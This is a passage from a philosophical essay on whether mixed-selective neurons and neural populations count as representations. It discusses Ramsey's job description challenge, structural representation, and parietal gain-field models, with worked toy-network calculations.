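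Recruitment at the readout is therefore enough for Shea too, as long as the readout belongs to a system with a task function. He expects many states to contribute together, and he doesn't require a dedicated consumer or a correlation that predates learning. But the processing must implement an algorithm that makes sense given the correlations. "Count the lamps, and subtract two if both are lit" makes sense. The readout that learned to work with *d* computes −3*a* + *b* + 2*d*, which is much harder to see as a sensible procedure, although the robot would do equally well with it. Most units in a large random layer therefore have a weaker claim to be representations than *c* does, even when their weights are just as well trained.

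Ramsey's rebuttal has less force here than it had against Dretske. A gun discharges by one route from one kind of input, so the discharge is hardly a robust outcome and the firing pin probably has no task function. The causes inside the robot explain why it stays outside the bay when both lamps are lit, but not why staying outside is a good idea. Explaining that requires mentioning how *c* relates to the lamps and the power.

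Ramsey could accept all this and still say that the explanation involves only a correlation, and ask why we should add that *c* stands in for anything. Shea answers that adding this lets us explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation, as when the faulty *c* leads the robot into a dead bay. The remaining disagreement, which is fairly narrow, is about whether a correlation that explains success in this way already amounts to content. A reader who thinks it does has an answer to the job description challenge.

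Miłkowski (2015), in *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, also requires that the system itself be able to detect that its information is wrong, for instance by comparing its predictions with what happens. Without that ability, he thinks, a representational explanation is spurious if a simpler causal one predicts the effects of interventions equally well. He applies this to the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning weights that rise as the engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. The governor responds to its own effects, but no part of it registers that an earlier signal was mistaken.

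The exclusive-or readout fails this test once training has stopped. Even during training, the error signal indicates only that the readout gave the wrong response, not that *c* was on when it shouldn't have been. Miłkowski's condition would exclude every relay considered so far, but it may exclude too much, because an animal can surely be wrong about where a predator is without being able to find out.

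### States that direct action

Many mixed-selective neurons respond to a combination of what an animal perceives and what it is about to do. Ward argues that the part concerning action needs its own standard. She calls states that shape what a system does "directive", and calls those that reliably bring about one specific behaviour "triggers". A spinal motoneuron is a trigger because a muscle contracts when it fires. She thinks nothing is gained by adding that the firing represents the command to contract.

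She proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours and its contribution is specific to that outcome. For example, activity in a monkey's premotor cortex may lead to grasping with different fingers, from different starting positions, depending on the object. Ascribing the content "grasp" to this activity helps explain how the monkey succeeds in varied conditions. Activity in the cerebellum that keeps a person upright also contributes to throwing a ball, but it contributes in the same way to many other actions, so it doesn't represent throwing.

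Suppose that, in the experiment where mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen, a neuron fires when the image is on the left and the mouse is about to turn the wheel. Its activity may follow the decision without influencing it, in which case it isn't directive. It may make the mouse more alert and so more likely to do anything, in which case its contribution isn't specific. If it does promote this particular choice, it may still just trigger one movement of the paws.

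The mice always responded by turning the wheel in the same way, so recordings from that task can't show whether the neuron is a trigger or a representation of the goal. An experimenter could find out by training mice on two gearings, one of which moves the image the opposite way to the wheel, and mixing them within a session with a cue for each. If stimulating the neuron brought the image to the centre under both gearings, it would do so through opposite movements, and the neuron would pass Ward's test. If stimulation always moved the paws in the same way, the neuron would be a trigger.

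The neuron also responds to the side of the image, but this doesn't count for or against its being a representation. Ward allows one state to carry information and shape behaviour at once, and she takes no position on whether receptors are representations, so the perceptual part of such a neuron's tuning has to meet some other standard.

The weak point in Ward's account is how it counts behaviours. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If these are different behaviours, the heart has several ways of moving blood and might count as a representation. Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation might fix how finely to divide behaviour, or that two behaviours might count as different only if a consumer treats them differently. The first suggestion makes a state's status depend on who is explaining what. The second brings back the question of what a consumer is. But opposite movements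 of a wheel are different by almost any standard, so this problem needn't delay the experiment.

### What lesions, stimulation and errors can show

Before they say that neural activity underlies a perception, neuroscientists often require evidence both that producing the activity changes what the subject reports and that preventing it impairs the related ability. Baker and colleagues cite the fusiform face area, a patch of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Electrical stimulation there makes people see something like a face, and damage to the area impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. These findings are strong evidence that the brain uses the area to process faces, but much weaker evidence about any one neuron, because stimulation and damage both affect huge numbers of neurons at once.

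Lesions can mislead in both directions. Removing *k* does great damage although *k* carries no information, and removing *c* doesn't affect the firing of the "either" readout although *c* has a weight of 1 there. In a large layer, most single lesions will have no measurable effect. A lesion that impairs one ability and spares others is better evidence than one that merely impairs, but it doesn't establish what the lost activity was about.

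Stimulation has a different weakness, which is that it can show what a connection can do without showing anything the system normally relies on. For example, holding *c* on makes the "either" readout fire when neither input is on, but in the intact circuit *c* is never on in that condition.

A more informative test is whether the effect fits the proposed content. Baker and colleagues contrast a stroke that disturbs a frog's prey-catching with stimulation of just the right neurons, which makes the frog behave as it would towards a worm. Both affect prey-catching, but the content "worm" predicts only the second effect. Similarly, if an experimenter turns *c* on when only *a* is on, the exclusive-or readout's total falls from 1 to −1, and the readout stays silent, as it does when both inputs are on. Removing *k* produces no such substitution of one condition for another, because *k* doesn't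 indicate any condition.

This is about the best evidence of use that interfering with a single unit can provide, but it won't be enough for Ramsey. A firing pin that slips forward also fires the gun as if someone had pulled the trigger, yet the pin doesn't represent the trigger being pulled.

Experimenters can sometimes learn which features of a stimulus an animal uses without touching its brain. Some studies suggest that frogs go after cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of worms just as they go after real worms, which implies that their prey-catching relies only on features the two have in common. Baker and colleagues warn that this inference assumes frogs use the same mechanism for both. The method also doesn't identify the neurons that carry those features.

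Error trials can also be studied without interfering with the neurons, which makes them attractive but limits what they can show. As with the monkeys that remembered sequences of pictures, something else may have caused both the unusual activity and the mistake. The pattern to look for is again a substitution, in which a neuron responds to picture A as it normally does to picture B, and the monkey then makes the response that B calls for. That makes the neuron a plausible source of the error, but the error may have started elsewhere and been passed to the neuron.

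If a neuron responds normally on error trials, the animal may not be using it, or a later stage may be misusing the good information it carries. People who put on prism glasses, which shift or flip what they see, at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Baker and colleagues point out that the visual system still has plenty of information about where the object is, and that the fault lies in how this information guides the reach. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to change the neuron's activity on error trials and see whether the wrong response changes with it.

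## Whether the units form a structure that mirrors the domain

A firing pin can pass most tests of use, but it cannot serve as a map. A map guides a walker because its distances and directions correspond to those on the ground. If the states of a mixed-selective population were related to one another as the conditions of a task are, the population might guide behaviour in a similar way. It could then meet Ramsey's challenge even if none of its units does so alone. Philosophers call such a set of states a structural representation, and Ramsey calls it an S-representation. Artiga observes that defenders of structural representations hope to keep some representational explanations in cognitive science without finding representations everywhere.

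### Two cars on an S-shaped track

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey compares two driverless cars that get round the same S-shaped track. One car has rods that stick out towards the walls. When a rod touches a wall, it turns the front wheels away from it. The other car can't sense the walls. It carries an S-shaped groove, and as the car moves forward, a rudder travels along the groove and turns the wheels.

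The rods are receptors, and a chain of causes (contact, push, turn) explains how the first car stays on the track. A similar chain explains each turn of the second car's wheels, but not why those turns keep it off the walls. To explain that, we have to mention that the groove has the same shape as the track. Ramsey concludes that the groove stands in for the track without needing an inner reader, and that this role is relevant to how the car uses it.

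The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski developed the comparison with maps into four conditions, which Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out as follows:

- **Structural similarity.** Parts of the structure pair off with parts of the target, and when a certain relation holds between two parts of the structure, a corresponding relation holds between their partners.
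- **Guidance of action.** The system relies on this similarity when it acts on the target.
- **Decouplability.** The structure can guide action while the target isn't affecting it.
- **Detectable error.** The system can find out that the structure is inaccurate.

A street map meets all four conditions. Someone in Buenos Aires can use a map of Tokyo to plan a trip, and will eventually notice if the map keeps sending them the wrong way. Ramsey's second car meets only the first three, because nothing in the car registers a crash as a sign that the groove is wrong. Gładziejewski's conditions are therefore stricter than Ramsey's.

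The second condition, that the system exploits the similarity, rules out most candidates, since similarity is easy to find and most of it is useless. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, turn this condition into a causal test. A system exploits a similarity if changing the degree of similarity would change how well the system performs. The car hits a wall if we straighten one bend in the groove, or if we leave the groove alone and change the track's shape, so its success depends on the match between the two and not just on the groove's shape.

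Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that more similarity helps only up to a point, because a map as detailed as the terrain would be too cumbersome to use. Their biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region that matters for memory and navigation. How strongly two place cells there tend to be active together corresponds to the distance between the places where they fire. On the standard hypothesis, rats use this structure to find food in mazes without reliable landmarks.

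### Do receptors have structure too?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski were partly answering Morgan, who argued in 2014 that receptors and structural representations are not two distinct kinds. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, lengthens as the room warms. Its possible lengths are ordered in the same way as the temperatures, so a standard receptor has a structure that mirrors its domain. If receptors are only relays, as Ramsey claims, structural representations may be relays too.

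The reply is that the thermostat doesn't depend on the order of the lengths. Suppose the strip were longest when the room was cold, shortest when it was mild, and in between when it was hot. The thermostat would work just as well if each length still switched the furnace on or off correctly. Shea gives a similar example in which vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, with higher-pitched calls for taller predators. The monkeys respond to each call separately, so they don't use the match between pitch and height.

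Facchin answers that every receptor depends on at least one structural similarity, in the order of states over time. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot, the thermostat's strip must pass through the corresponding states in the same order, or it will be in the wrong state at some moment. He is right that the thermostat would then fail. But a strip that is in the right state at each moment automatically matches the order, and the thermostat never compares one moment with another. If such a match satisfies the first two conditions, they are very easy to meet.

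Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish detectors, which react to the environment, from systems with internal models, which can initiate behaviour towards something absent. Facchin finds exceptions in robotics. One robot, designed by simulated evolution, tracked a moving target. When the target was out of view, one of the robot's touch-sensor units kept itself active by feeding its noisy output back into itself, which made the robot spin round and search.

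Facchin imagines a smoke detector on the ceiling of a building where fires also give off heavy fumes. The fumes linger near the floor after a fire has gone out, where the detector can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor that stores energy while the alarm rings and releases it slowly afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and also leaves more energy in the capacitor, so the alarm rings for as long as the fumes remain. The engineer then adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms the fire. According to Facchin, the capacitor now meets all four conditions, yet it works only as a battery.

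Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, offer three solutions. The first is to add a fifth condition that maps meet and capacitors don't, though Lee and Calder admit that nobody has proposed one. The second is to specify the existing conditions more finely or treat them as matters of degree, so that a rich structure with many usable relations counts for more than a simple one. The third is to accept that a few elaborate receptors are representations. Lee and Calder point out that this would not make representation trivial, since a single neuron that fires in response to a stimulus still fails the conditions.

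The appeal to degree is the most useful of these for mixed populations. The capacitor's energy can only be higher or lower, and it affects only how long the alarm rings. A street map contains thousands of relations and can guide someone along a route that nobody has tried before. The case for calling a population a structural representation is stronger if the system uses many relations among the population's states, especially in new situations.

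Facchin later changed his mind about receptors. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that no receptor can satisfy guidance of action and decouplability together. The similarity a receptor depends on is a match in time between its states and the world. When the brain reuses the receptor in imagination or planning, that match is lost, yet the loss helps the animal. So the match can't be what makes the offline use succeed. This argument does not rule out the capacitor, however. Because the fire affects both the capacitor and the fumes, the capacitor keeps in step with fumes that never touch it.

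### Has anyone observed such a structure in a brain?

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, claim that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations, and that representations are therefore as well established as neurons. To establish that a signal is a sensory representation, they say, an experimenter must show that it carries information about something outside the system, that similar signals map systematically onto similar external states, and that the system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

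Experiments can establish that some signals meet all three criteria, but whether this amounts to observing a representation depends on whether the criteria are right. Zoe Drayson objects that what counts as observing a representation still depends on theoretical assumptions, as Artiga and Martínez (2025) report in *Editors' introduction*. Ramsey would not share these particular assumptions, because a thermostat's strip seems to meet the three criteria.

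The title of Facchin's later paper reverses Thomson and Piccinini's, but he mainly argues against a stricter position than theirs. Some philosophers hold both that neuroscience explains the mind by describing physical mechanisms and that neural representations are structural. If both views are right, Facchin argues, the structures must be physical parts of the brain that researchers can find. He claims that nobody has found any, and that these philosophers must therefore give up either the representations or the commitment to mechanisms.

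Mixed selectivity is central to his case. In his definition, a structural similarity pairs each part of the map with one part of the target, but neurons rarely respond to only one thing. Place cells, for example, also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events. He compares a neuron with several targets to a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome. A map can still work with a few such dots, but not if most of its dots are like this. He also cites evidence that as animals develop and their movements improve, more sites in the motor cortex control several parts of a limb or body. If the motor cortex were a map of the body, this mixing would make the map worse while improving the animal's movement.

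Some striking similarities also appear to do nothing. The brain area that receives touch signals is laid out roughly like the body. Facchin describes an experiment in which researchers placed infrared sensors all around rats' heads and connected them to this area. The connections followed the body layout in some rats but not in others. The first group learned faster, but both groups eventually told the lights apart equally well. The faster learning is some evidence that the layout matters, though perhaps for reasons other than representation, such as shorter wiring.

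A defender can answer the objection about multiple targets by considering populations instead of single neurons. A population's pattern of activity in one condition can have a single target even if every neuron in it has many targets. Researchers often study these patterns with representational similarity analysis, which measures how different the activity is for each pair of conditions. The results often resemble people's judgements of how similar the stimuli are.

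Facchin replies that researchers compute the resulting table of differences and that no brain contains it. The patterns themselves can't be parts of one physical map either, because a population can be in only one of them at a time, while the points on a paper map are all present at once. Shea's definition avoids this problem by allowing a collection of representations to have structure, but Facchin objects that a collection is abstract and so can't be part of a mechanism.

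This last objection seems too strong. The connections that determine which pattern occurs in each condition are physical and all exist at once, and experimenters can change them. A person can also find a route with a phone map that shows one street at a time. Defenders will find it harder to show that something in the brain uses the relations between patterns.

In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) offer a defence that suits mixed populations better. They drop the requirement of a single exact correspondence and argue that the same neural states can take part in several partial correspondences at once. On their account, a system represents when it compares these correspondences and detects inconsistencies between them, so responding to two variables doesn't disqualify a state. But they accept that similarity analysis can't fully characterise a representational mechanism,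 and a linear readout that just adds up its inputs doesn't compare correspondences.

### How mixing can erase the structure

We can calculate how mixing affects a population's structure in a small case. Suppose units *a* and *b* each follow a different two-valued variable, so that the conditions 00, 01, 10 and 11 are the corners of a square. Conditions that differ in one variable are 1 apart, and those that differ in both are √2, or about 1.41, apart. These distances mirror the domain, since conditions that differ in more variables are further apart.

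Now add a unit *x* that is on when exactly one of the two variables is 1. The four conditions become:

- 00 is (0, 0, 0)
- 01 is (0, 1, 1)
- 10 is (1, 0, 1)
- 11 is (1, 1, 0)

Any two of these points differ in exactly two places, so all six distances are 1.41 and the points form a regular tetrahedron. A readout can still recover either variable from *a* or *b*, and it can now also solve exclusive or. But the distances no longer show that 00 has more in common with 01 than with 11.

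There are 24 ways to pair four states with four conditions. In the square, only 8 of them keep similar conditions close together. In the tetrahedron, all 24 preserve the distances equally well, so the structure doesn't narrow down which state stands for which condition. The tetrahedron arguably mirrors a domain in which all conditions are equally different, but so would any four equally spaced states, whatever they responded to.

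The size of the loss depends on the strength of *x*. Let its activity be *g* when it is on and 0 when it is off. Conditions that differ in one variable are then √(1 + *g*²) apart, while those that differ in both stay 1.41 apart. The last two columns give the results for two readouts. One learns to detect *a* from conditions 00 and 10 only and is then tested on 01 and 11. It weights each unit by how much its activity differs between the two training conditions and sets its threshold halfway between them. The other learns exclusive or from all four conditions.

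| Strength of *x* | One difference | Two differences | Detects *a* in new conditions | Solves exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | Always | No |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | Always | Yes |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | At chance | Yes |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Never | Yes |

At a strength of 0.5, for example, the first readout computes *a* + 0.5*x* and compares the total with a threshold of 0.625. The total is 0.25 in condition 01 and 1 in condition 11, so the readout is correct in both. At a strength of 1, both totals equal the threshold.

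So full mixing, as in the third row, lets a readout learn any division of the conditions, but it removes the similarity structure that would make the population like a map. This weakens the case that the population is a structural representation of the task. Random expansion need not remove that structure, since similar inputs stayed close together in the model of the locust's sense of smell.

Each row of the table contains the same information, because the activity always identifies the condition exactly. This illustrates a result by Stephen Mann that Artiga and Martínez summarise. The organisation of a set of states can carry additional information, but some unstructured set could always carry just as much. Mann suggests that if structure has an advantage, it is that it makes problems easier to solve. Here, structure lets a readout trained on two conditions handle two more.

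In the last row, the conditions that differ in both variables are closest together. This is a poor map of the two variables but a good map of a domain in which those conditions have the same consequences. In Wójcik and colleagues' study, monkeys developed prefrontal activity of roughly this kind as they learned which combinations earned a reward. So learning can replace a structure that mirrors the stimuli with one that mirrors what matters to the animal.

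### Geometries in between

Real populations can combine some similarity structure with a good deal of flexibility, as in the second row. The best-known evidence comes from *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2020). Two monkeys saw one of four pictures on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Only some correct responses earned a reward. The task switched without warning between two contexts, which differed in the responses and outcomes that went with the pictures. After a switch, the monkeys used their experience with some pictures to adjust their responses to others they hadn't yet seen in the new context.

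Four pictures and two contexts make eight conditions. Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampus and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, and measured three things:

- **Cross-condition generalisation.** They tested whether a decoder for context, say, also worked in conditions left out of its training.
- **Parallelism.** They checked whether moving from one context to the other shifted the activity in the same direction whatever the other variables were. In a square or a cube, it does.
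- **Readable divisions.** As a measure of dimensionality, they averaged a decoder's accuracy over all 35 equal splits of the eight conditions, as Wójcik and colleagues later did.

Before the picture appeared, decoders for context generalised to new conditions in all three areas. Decoders could also read out many divisions of the conditions that matched no task variable, which would be impossible if the activity formed a perfect cube. So the populations neither mirrored the task exactly nor mixed its variables completely. In the hippocampus, decoders could recover the monkey's previous action but did not generalise across conditions. A decoder can therefore recover a variable that lacks the structure that supports generalisation.

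Courellis and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, found a closer connection between such geometry and behaviour. They recorded from neurosurgical patients who performed a similar task. Context took on this generalisable format in the hippocampus only when patients had learned to infer the new rules after a switch. The format appeared whether patients had worked out the structure by trial and error or an experimenter had explained it to them.

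These populations partly meet Gładziejewski's four conditions. The geometry partly mirrors the structure of the task. The activity distinguished the contexts when nothing on the screen indicated which one applied, which is at least modest decoupling. The animals also changed their behaviour after unexpected outcomes, so something corrected whatever they were relying on. It is less clear whether the geometry guided action. It appeared only in people who could infer, but some other change in the brain could have produced both the geometry and the ability to infer.

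### Who uses the geometry?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal test gives a definite result for the small network. Suppose the readout that learned to detect *a* from two conditions relearns from the same two at each strength of *x*. As the strength rises from 0.5 to 2, its success in the other two conditions falls from 100% to zero, although the information in the population never changes. The similarity structure therefore affects success. But if the readout trains on all four conditions, it can learn to rely on *a* alone and succeed at every strength. In that case the distances don't affect its success, and only an analyst would notice them.

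So one readout can use a population's structure while another does not, depending on whether the readout has to handle conditions it did not learn from. Tasks like Bernardi and colleagues', in which monkeys had to extend what they learned from some pictures to others, are therefore better tests of structural representation. There is also less reason to attribute structural representations to animals that have practised every combination thousands of times, however orderly their neural activity looks.

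Even an exploited geometry might be less like a map than it appears. The square in the first row comes from two independent detectors. A readout that relies on *a* generalises across *b* because it is unaffected by *b*, just as a thermometer works at any humidity. Facchin makes the related point that a thermometer in one room and a hygrometer in another needn't jointly represent anything. We therefore can't use generalisation to distinguish a structural representation from a pair of good receptors, even when the signal for each variable is spread over many mixed cells.

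A researcher would also need evidence that the system uses relations between states, as a traveller uses a map to compare two routes. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on Shea's work, suggests that a simulation could be a path through a space of states in which nearby states represent similar things. A rat that plans a detour by activating place cells along a route it has never taken would be doing something like this. Changing which cells activate one another would then change the routes the rat considers, even if each cell still responded to its usual place.

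The experiments on monkeys and patients don't show this about context. A useful next step would be to find the direction in which activity shifts between contexts for two of the pictures, then push the population's activity in that direction while the monkey looks at a third. If the monkey responded as it would in the other context, something downstream would be using a shift that the pictures share. But a single cell that responded only to context could have the same effect, so an experimenter would still need to find a choice that depends on how several states are arranged.

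## A worked case: parietal gain fields

To reach for a cup, an animal needs to know where the cup is relative to its body. Its eyes register only where the cup's image falls on the retina, and the image shifts with every eye movement even if the cup stays put. As long as the head is still, the cup's direction from the head equals its direction from the line of gaze plus the direction in which the eyes are pointing. This makes a good test case because the relation the neurons would have to respect is a fact of geometry, not a rule an experimenter made up. The parietal cortex contains many mixed-selective neurons that look suited to computing this sum, but researchers disagree about whether the brain uses them for it.

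In degrees, with positive numbers for rightward directions:

head-centred location = retinal location + eye position

If the cup is 10 degrees to the right of the line of gaze and the eyes point 5 degrees to the left, the cup is 5 degrees to the right of the head's midline. It is in the same position if the animal looks straight at it with its eyes turned 5 degrees to the right. Adding the two angles gives an approximation because of the geometry of eye rotation, but Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, consider it reasonably accurate for angles below 40 degrees.

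### What the recordings showed

People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex often can't reach accurately for things they see, even when their visual field tests are normal. In *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, Andersen and Zipser (1988) took this as a reason to look there for neurons that locate objects relative to the body.

Andersen, Essick and Siegel (1985) recorded from one part of this region, area 7a, in monkeys with their heads fixed. While the monkey looked straight ahead, they mapped each cell's receptive field, the region in which a flash of light made the cell respond. The monkey then looked at nine points in turn, spaced 20 degrees apart on a grid. Each time, the light flashed in the same position relative to the point of gaze, so it always fell on the same part of the retina. A cell sensitive only to retinal location should have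 responded equally all nine times.

Many cells responded differently depending on where the monkey was looking. One fired strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. Yet when the researchers mapped receptive fields at several eye positions, the peaks stayed in the same place on the retina. Eye position changed only how strongly the cells responded, a kind of modulation called a gain field. A cell's firing rate is well described as its response to the retinal location multiplied by a factor that depends on eye position.

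Turning the eyes also moves the image of the room across the retina, which might have affected the cells' responses. The researchers therefore made many of the recordings in darkness, except for the flash and the point the monkey was looking at. For 12 cells, they also used prisms that made the monkey turn its eyes without shifting the background image, and the responses of 11 still depended on eye position.

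Andersen and Zipser had complete gain fields for 87 cells, 16 of which showed no effect of eye position on the visual response. In 39% of the other 71, the response rose steadily as gaze moved in one direction, like a tilted plane. Another 38% showed a tilt with bumps, and the remaining 23% showed no tilt and usually had a peak at some eye position. They report never finding a cell that responded to one head-centred location at every eye position. Pouget and Sejnowski mention preliminary evidence for such cells in the nearby ventral intraparietal area, but only a few elsewhere.

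### A network that learned the sum

Even if no single cell in area 7a tracks head-centred location, the population might still make it available. Zipser and Andersen tested this idea with an artificial network. Its inputs were a 10-by-10 array of retinal units with bell-shaped receptive fields, and four units for horizontal and vertical eye position. These fed a hidden layer, which fed two or four output units. Backpropagation adjusted the initially random connections to make the outputs rise or fall steadily with the head-centred location of the stimulus. After about 1,000 trials, the network's error had fallen to 8 degrees, the spacing between the centres of the retinal receptive fields, and it kept falling with further training.

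Zipser and Andersen did not specify what the hidden units should respond to. After training, the units had receptive fields that stayed fixed on the retina. Eye position scaled their responses up or down, mostly as a linear function of its horizontal and vertical components. Zipser recalls that this was unexpected, and says that the hidden units could account in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area.

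A hidden unit adds up its inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. On the lower part of the curve, where the slope is increasing, a given visual input raises the output more if the eye-position input has already raised the total. So units that sum their inputs can behave as though they multiplied them.

The network matched the neurons only partly. It did not produce the peaked gain fields of the 23%, and its trained units seldom had receptive fields as irregular as those of the most complex neurons, which looked more like its untrained units. Monkeys are also unlikely to learn by backpropagation. That matters less than it might seem, because *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, by Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, reports similar behaviour in a network that learned by reinforcement.

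These results make it plausible that learning could produce gain fields in a brain that needed head-centred locations. They are much weaker evidence that the neurons' job is to supply those locations. We know what the hidden units are for because Zipser and Andersen trained the network to output head-centred locations. The neurons resemble the hidden units only in what they respond to, and units with the same responses could serve other tasks.

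### One layer, many readouts

Pouget and Sejnowski developed that last possibility into a theory. They propose that parietal neurons act as basis functions, a set of functions whose weighted sums can approximate almost any function of the same inputs. Sines and cosines are the most familiar example. In their model, the response *h* of one unit is a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) of retinal location *r* times a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of eye position *e*:

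*h* = exp(−(*r* − *r*₀)² / 2σ²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(*e* − *e*₀) / *T*))

Here *r*₀ is the unit's preferred retinal location and σ is the width of its receptive field. The sigmoid reaches half its maximum at eye position *e*₀, and *T* sets how gradually it rises. A linear readout then takes a weighted sum of the responses:

output = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

A unit might have a preferred retinal location of 10 degrees, a width of 10, a sigmoid centred on 0, and a slope constant *T* of 5. For a stimulus at retinal 10 with the eyes at −5, the Gaussian is 1 and the sigmoid is 1/(1 + exp(1)), so the response is about 0.27. For a stimulus at retinal 0 with the eyes at 5, the Gaussian is 0.61 and the sigmoid is 0.73, so the response is 0.44. The responses differ even though both stimuli are at head-centred 5. A stimulus at retinal 20 with the eyes at 5 also gives 0.44, although it is at head-centred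 25.

A readout of 12 such units can recover what this one loses. One partner unit has the same retinal preference but a sigmoid centred on −10, and the readout subtracts the original unit's response from the partner's. Both sigmoids are close to 1 when the eyes are far to the right and close to 0 when they are far to the left, so the difference is large only when the eyes are near −5. The pair picks out retinal locations near 10 combined with eye positions near −5, which add up to 5. Five more pairs can pick out other combinations with the same sum, such as retinal 0 with the eyes at 5, and the readout adds the six differences.

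| Retinal location | Eye position | Head-centred location | The single unit | Readout for head-centred 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 20 | −15 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The readout responds equally to the three stimuli at head-centred location 5 and much less to the one at 25. One weighted sum of the population's responses therefore provides information about head-centred location, even though the single unit's response to stimuli at location 5 varies more than tenfold.

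The nonlinear mixing is essential because this is the exclusive-or problem again, with degrees in place of ones and zeros. A readout that prefers a head-centred position of 5° has to respond strongly to a retinal position of 10° with the eyes at −5° and to a retinal position of 0° with the eyes at 5°. It has to respond weakly to the other two pairings of the same values, which put the stimulus at 15° and −5° relative to the head. No weighted sum of purely additive units can produce this pattern of responses.

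Most of the recorded neurons seem to meet this requirement. By Pouget and Sejnowski's count, visual and eye-position signals interacted nonlinearly in 71% of the cells that could be tested, and the data for the other 29% fitted either a linear or a nonlinear interaction. The gain must also vary nonlinearly with eye position to give a basis set, yet 80% of the gain fields looked at least partly planar. Pouget and Sejnowski answer that a sigmoid sampled at only nine points can look like a plane. They also extended the fitted planes for 174 cells and found that many cells would stop firing within 40 degrees of straight ahead, so their gain can't be linear over the normal range of eye movements.

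In their own simulation, Pouget and Sejnowski trained two readouts on the same layer of 121 units. One had to respond to a head-centred location and the other to a retinal location, both regardless of eye position. Both learned their targets to within 3% on average. So the two frames of reference coexist in the layer, as Pouget and Sejnowski say, "on equal footing". Andersen and Buneo (2002) similarly hold that groups of parietal cells generally have no single frame of reference, but that other neurons can read out locations from them in several.

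### What the tests say about the unit

Andersen and Zipser generously describe their cells as coding location relative to the head in a way that depends on eye position. Any unit that responds best to one retinal location at one eye position must also respond best to the sum of the two, which is a location relative to the head, but that doesn't make it a detector of that location.

A poorly chosen set of trials can hide this. Suppose an experimenter tests the worked unit only with retinal locations 0 and 10 and eye positions −5 and 5. The unit responds differently to each of the four combinations, so its response identifies the condition. On the scores defined by Pohl and colleagues, its sensitivity is 1 for retinal location, eye position and head-centred location. Its specificity is 0.75 for head-centred location and 0.5 for the other two, so head-centred location looks like the best candidate.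 But the invariance score is 0, because a change in eye position alters the response even when head-centred location stays the same.

"Eye position" may not be the right name for the second variable. When a monkey's head and body are fixed, the direction of its eyes in the head, the direction of its gaze relative to the body, and the direction of its gaze relative to the room all change together, so running more trials would not distinguish them. According to *Separate body and world referenced representations of visual space*, gain fields in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) are referenced to the body, while those in area 7a are referenced to the world.

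So covariation gives no clear reason to say that the unit represents where things are relative to the head. Use gives a stronger reason to call the units representations in the models, where readouts plainly depend on them, but it suggests an odd content for a single unit. The example unit has a weight of −1 in the readout for head-centred 5 and +1 in a readout built the same way for head-centred 15, where the partner's response is subtracted from its own. The same burst of activity therefore counts against one location and in favour of another. A defender can say that the unit's content is whatever both readouts use, roughly "something near 10 degrees right of gaze, with the eyes not far to the left". That content is awkward to put into words, but it helps explain why both readouts succeed.

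The population has a better claim to structure. As retinal location and eye position vary, the whole layer's activity moves over a two-dimensional sheet, on which neighbouring points stand for similar combinations. All the combinations that put a stimulus at the same head-centred location lie along a diagonal line across the sheet. A readout can use this arrangement. The six pairs in the example are centred on combinations such as (10, −5) and (0, 5), but the readout also gives 0.74 for (5, 0), halfway between them. If each unit had responded only to a single exact combination, the readout would have given no response there.

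Gain fields differ most from random mixing in how predictable their responses are. Because the response is a product, an experimenter who tests nine retinal locations at one eye position, and nine eye positions at one of those retinal locations, can predict the other 64 combinations from 17 measurements. A random unit's responses to arbitrary conditions don't allow such predictions. The order in gain fields also reflects something about the world, since small changes in where an object is or where the eyes point usually call for small changes in a reach.

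Still, gain-field units, like random units, don't have to be chosen to suit what the readouts will compute. Pouget and Sejnowski found in simulations that a wide variety of nonlinear functions would work as basis functions, and they count this independence from the readouts as an advantage. The redrawing argument therefore applies to the worked unit too. The order gives a reason to regard the layer as a structure that mirrors combinations of retinal location and eye position, but less reason to think that this unit has to be about anything in particular.

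### Computing a sum and representing a location

According to NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?*, the philosopher Rick Grush used Zipser and Andersen's model to raise a more general problem. In *The Semantic Challenge to Computational Neuroscience* (2001), Grush asks how to distinguish computation, understood as processing information that is genuinely about something, from any complex causal process that happens to follow a computable rule. Lappi (2005) takes up the question in *On Facing Up to the Semantic Challenge*, pointing out that we can simulate countless physical systems on a computer although they aren't computers themselves.

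Zipser and Andersen's network turns two inputs into an output that equals their sum. A river does the same where two streams join, since the flow below the junction equals the sum of the flows above it. Yet nobody thinks that the river is doing arithmetic or that the streams stand for numbers. If summing is all we mean when we say that the network computes head-centred location, we have given no reason to treat it differently from the river.

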